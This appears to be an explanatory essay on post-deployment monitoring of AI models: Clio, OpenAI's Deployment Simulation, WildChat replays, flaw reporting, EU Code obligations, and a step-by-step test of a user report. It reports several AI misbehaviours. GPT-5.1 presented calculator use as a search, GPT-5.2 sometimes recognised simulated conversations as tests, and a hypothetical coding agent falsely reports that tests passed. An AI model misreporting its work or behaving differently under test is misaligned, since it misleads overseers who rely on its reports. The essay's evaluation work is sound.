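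A product's structured feedback tool can attach the version, settings and server to each report, as Codex's did in 2025. Forum posts lack much of this information. If the product also asks randomly chosen users how a session went, the provider gets a rate that doesn't depend on who chose to complain. However, only the provider sees all the reports.

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, analyzes conversations that nobody has reported (Tamkin et al.). A model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see only the results left after Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

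In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio placed 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could cheaply check whether conversations in which the assistant forgot earlier instructions had become a larger share of the total since last week's update. However, the 94% applies to sorting by topic, and a subtle fault is harder to recognize than a topic such as gardening.

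Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "none", Claude will name one every time. The results will then greatly overstate how often things go wrong, and analysts can't easily catch the error because they can't read the conversations.

Outside researchers' access to conversation data is new and limited. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and received only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidentiality, accuracy and information that might help people misuse Claude, but it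 could not block unflattering findings. It removed or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study. METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage. Studying drift requires the same kind of sample, although some differences may arise because people give a new model different work.

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method estimates how a new model will behave before its release. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then check the replacements for unwanted behavior. OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of behavior before the launch and compared them with the model's behavior afterward.

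Across the models studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred in 10 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. In a retrospective trial, the method also revealed that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, without anyone having specified that behavior in advance. GPT-5.2 had little chance to adjust its behavior for the test, since it judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. It recognized conventional tests such as SWE-bench almost every time.

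OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so it could easily miss a rare file deletion. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation. It would probably have missed a fault like Claude Code's discarded reasoning, which caused problems over many turns and came from a product update, not a new model.

Independent evaluators can't repeat this with OpenAI's data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting failure rates were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But the errors were about 37 times larger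 for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents than for the rest. WildChat is therefore useful for checking whether a chatbot makes things up, but it is a poor substitute for a coding agent's logs.

Flaw reporting deals with individual failures that an outsider can document. *FLARE-AI* (2026) finds that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that companies don't normally share the reports they receive, even when a flaw affects other companies' models. The project behind it has built a shared reporting tool, but according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), the tool is still a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organizations. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard forms, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and coordination centers that would forward reports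 to whoever subscribes to a tag such as "Llama 3.3". If the same failure appeared in three companies' models on the same day, a center could tell that one company's servers were probably not the cause.

| Source | What it adds to public complaints | Who can see the data |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback inside the product | Version, settings and server; a rate, if the product asks random users | The provider |
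| Clio (Anthropic Insights) | How common a topic or problem is among conversations nobody reported | Anthropic sees summaries; selected researchers see reviewed summaries |
| Deployment Simulation | Estimated failure rates before release | OpenAI |
| WildChat | Rough failure rates that outsiders can calculate | Anyone |
| Shared flaw reports | A documented case that several companies can check | Whoever receives the report |

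### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names several of these signals. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Commission says its AI Office can enforce the underlying rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing ones from August 2027.

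Measure 3.5 of that chapter requires companies that sign to monitor a model after they put it on the market. Its example methods include collecting feedback from end users, setting up public leaderboards and community-run evaluations, and monitoring public forums and social media "for patterns of use". Companies have to consider the examples but don't have to adopt them all. A company that offers the model in its own products also has to monitor it there. For Anthropic or OpenAI, that monitoring would cover the harness and the system prompt.

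Companies do this monitoring to assess systemic risks. The code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, and the code gives examples such as risks to public mental health. A model that flattered large numbers of people into dangerous beliefs might qualify, but a coding agent that became forgetful almost certainly would not. The code therefore gives companies little reason to investigate most of the complaints in developers' forums.

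Under Measure 9.1, a separate part of the code, companies have to review sources such as news reports, social media posts and incident databases to find serious incidents. If a company establishes or suspects that its model led to a death, it has to make a first report within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to health or property, it has 15 days. A single post can matter here because companies have to explain what happened and why, and don't need to establish a failure rate first.

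### Objections

Providers can game public signals, for example by suppressing a mocked phrase, and rivals can game them with rigged votes or invented complaints. Anthropic considered whether someone might plant conversations to skew a study done with Clio, and judged this impractical in the study's appendix, partly because it announces the sampling dates only afterward. Gaming does the least damage when a signal leads only to a check. A hundred fake complaints may waste a few hours of an engineer's time, but they can't make an unchanged model fail a controlled comparison. Unpublished tests similarly limit what a provider gains by suppressing one phrase.

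Attention can also go to the loudest users. Random samples of conversations only partly fix this, because heavy users have more conversations to sample. Sampling one conversation per account would correct for that. Missing users are harder to correct for. Anthropic's pilot left out business and API customers, and OpenAI simulated only conversations from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models. Clio's minimum group size, which protects privacy, also hides faults that affect only a few people, such as speakers of a small language. Individual reports remain the best way to hear from them.

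Privacy is a serious objection to analyzing conversations at all. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and they argue that protections like Clio's are insufficient. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible such an attack would be and described improvements it was exploring. A team at Imperial College London audited the data from the August release and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker. This unsettled dispute is a reason to ask for consent, limit who sees the results and start with reports that users chose to send.

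The last objection is that laboratories will fix what people mock before they fix what is harmful. A pet phrase that wastes one second for each of 100,000 users wastes about 28 hours. A bug that destroys a 40-hour week of work for each of 20 people wastes 800 hours, but the phrase will probably inspire more jokes. Laboratories would put the bug first if they ranked reports by expected harm instead of by shares or upvotes.

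Ranking can't help with harms that users never report. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation only because the user seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A satisfied scammer would have shown no distress, and the victim wasn't part of the conversation. Complaints therefore can't replace tests in which people deliberately try to get a model to do harm.

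### From a first report to a controlled test

Suppose a user reports that, since an update, a coding agent says all tests have passed when some have failed. A laboratory or outside evaluator could handle the report as follows.

1. Record the report before judging it. Save the prompt, files, date, product version, model name and effort setting, plus the log if the user agrees. Ask whether the user had already read similar complaints. Keep reports that come to nothing on the same list.

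2. Consider the possible harm. If the agent might be deleting files, warn users or switch off the feature while testing continues. A false claim about tests is serious but can usually wait a day.

3. State a claim that a test could refute, and fix the scoring rule. Here the claim is that when at least one test fails, the new version says that all passed more often than the old version did.

4. Rerun the user's task 20 times in fresh sessions with the same settings. If the agent never makes the false claim, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 14%, so a severe report should stay open.

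5. Look for the behavior elsewhere. A provider can search a sample of sessions, and an outsider can ask for logs from users who haven't joined the discussion. The denominator is the number of sessions in which a test failed, since the agent can't make this mistake in the others.

6. Compare the old and new versions on fresh projects, some with failing tests and some without. Run them in random order over the same hours, and don't tell whoever scores the results which version produced them. About 60 runs of each version with failing tests give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise to 15% takes nearly 700. If nobody can still run the old version or has saved comparable results from it, the test can establish how often the fault occurs now but not whether the update caused it.

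7. If the versions differ, change one layer at a time. Put the old harness around the new model, then restore the old system prompt, then the old effort setting. The layer that makes the difference disappear is the likely cause, and a repeat on new projects guards against a lucky result.

8. Repair the fault and run the comparison again. Add the new tasks to the tests that every later update has to pass, and check whether the original user still sees the problem.

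9. Publish the method, the number of runs and the result, including when the two versions performed the same.
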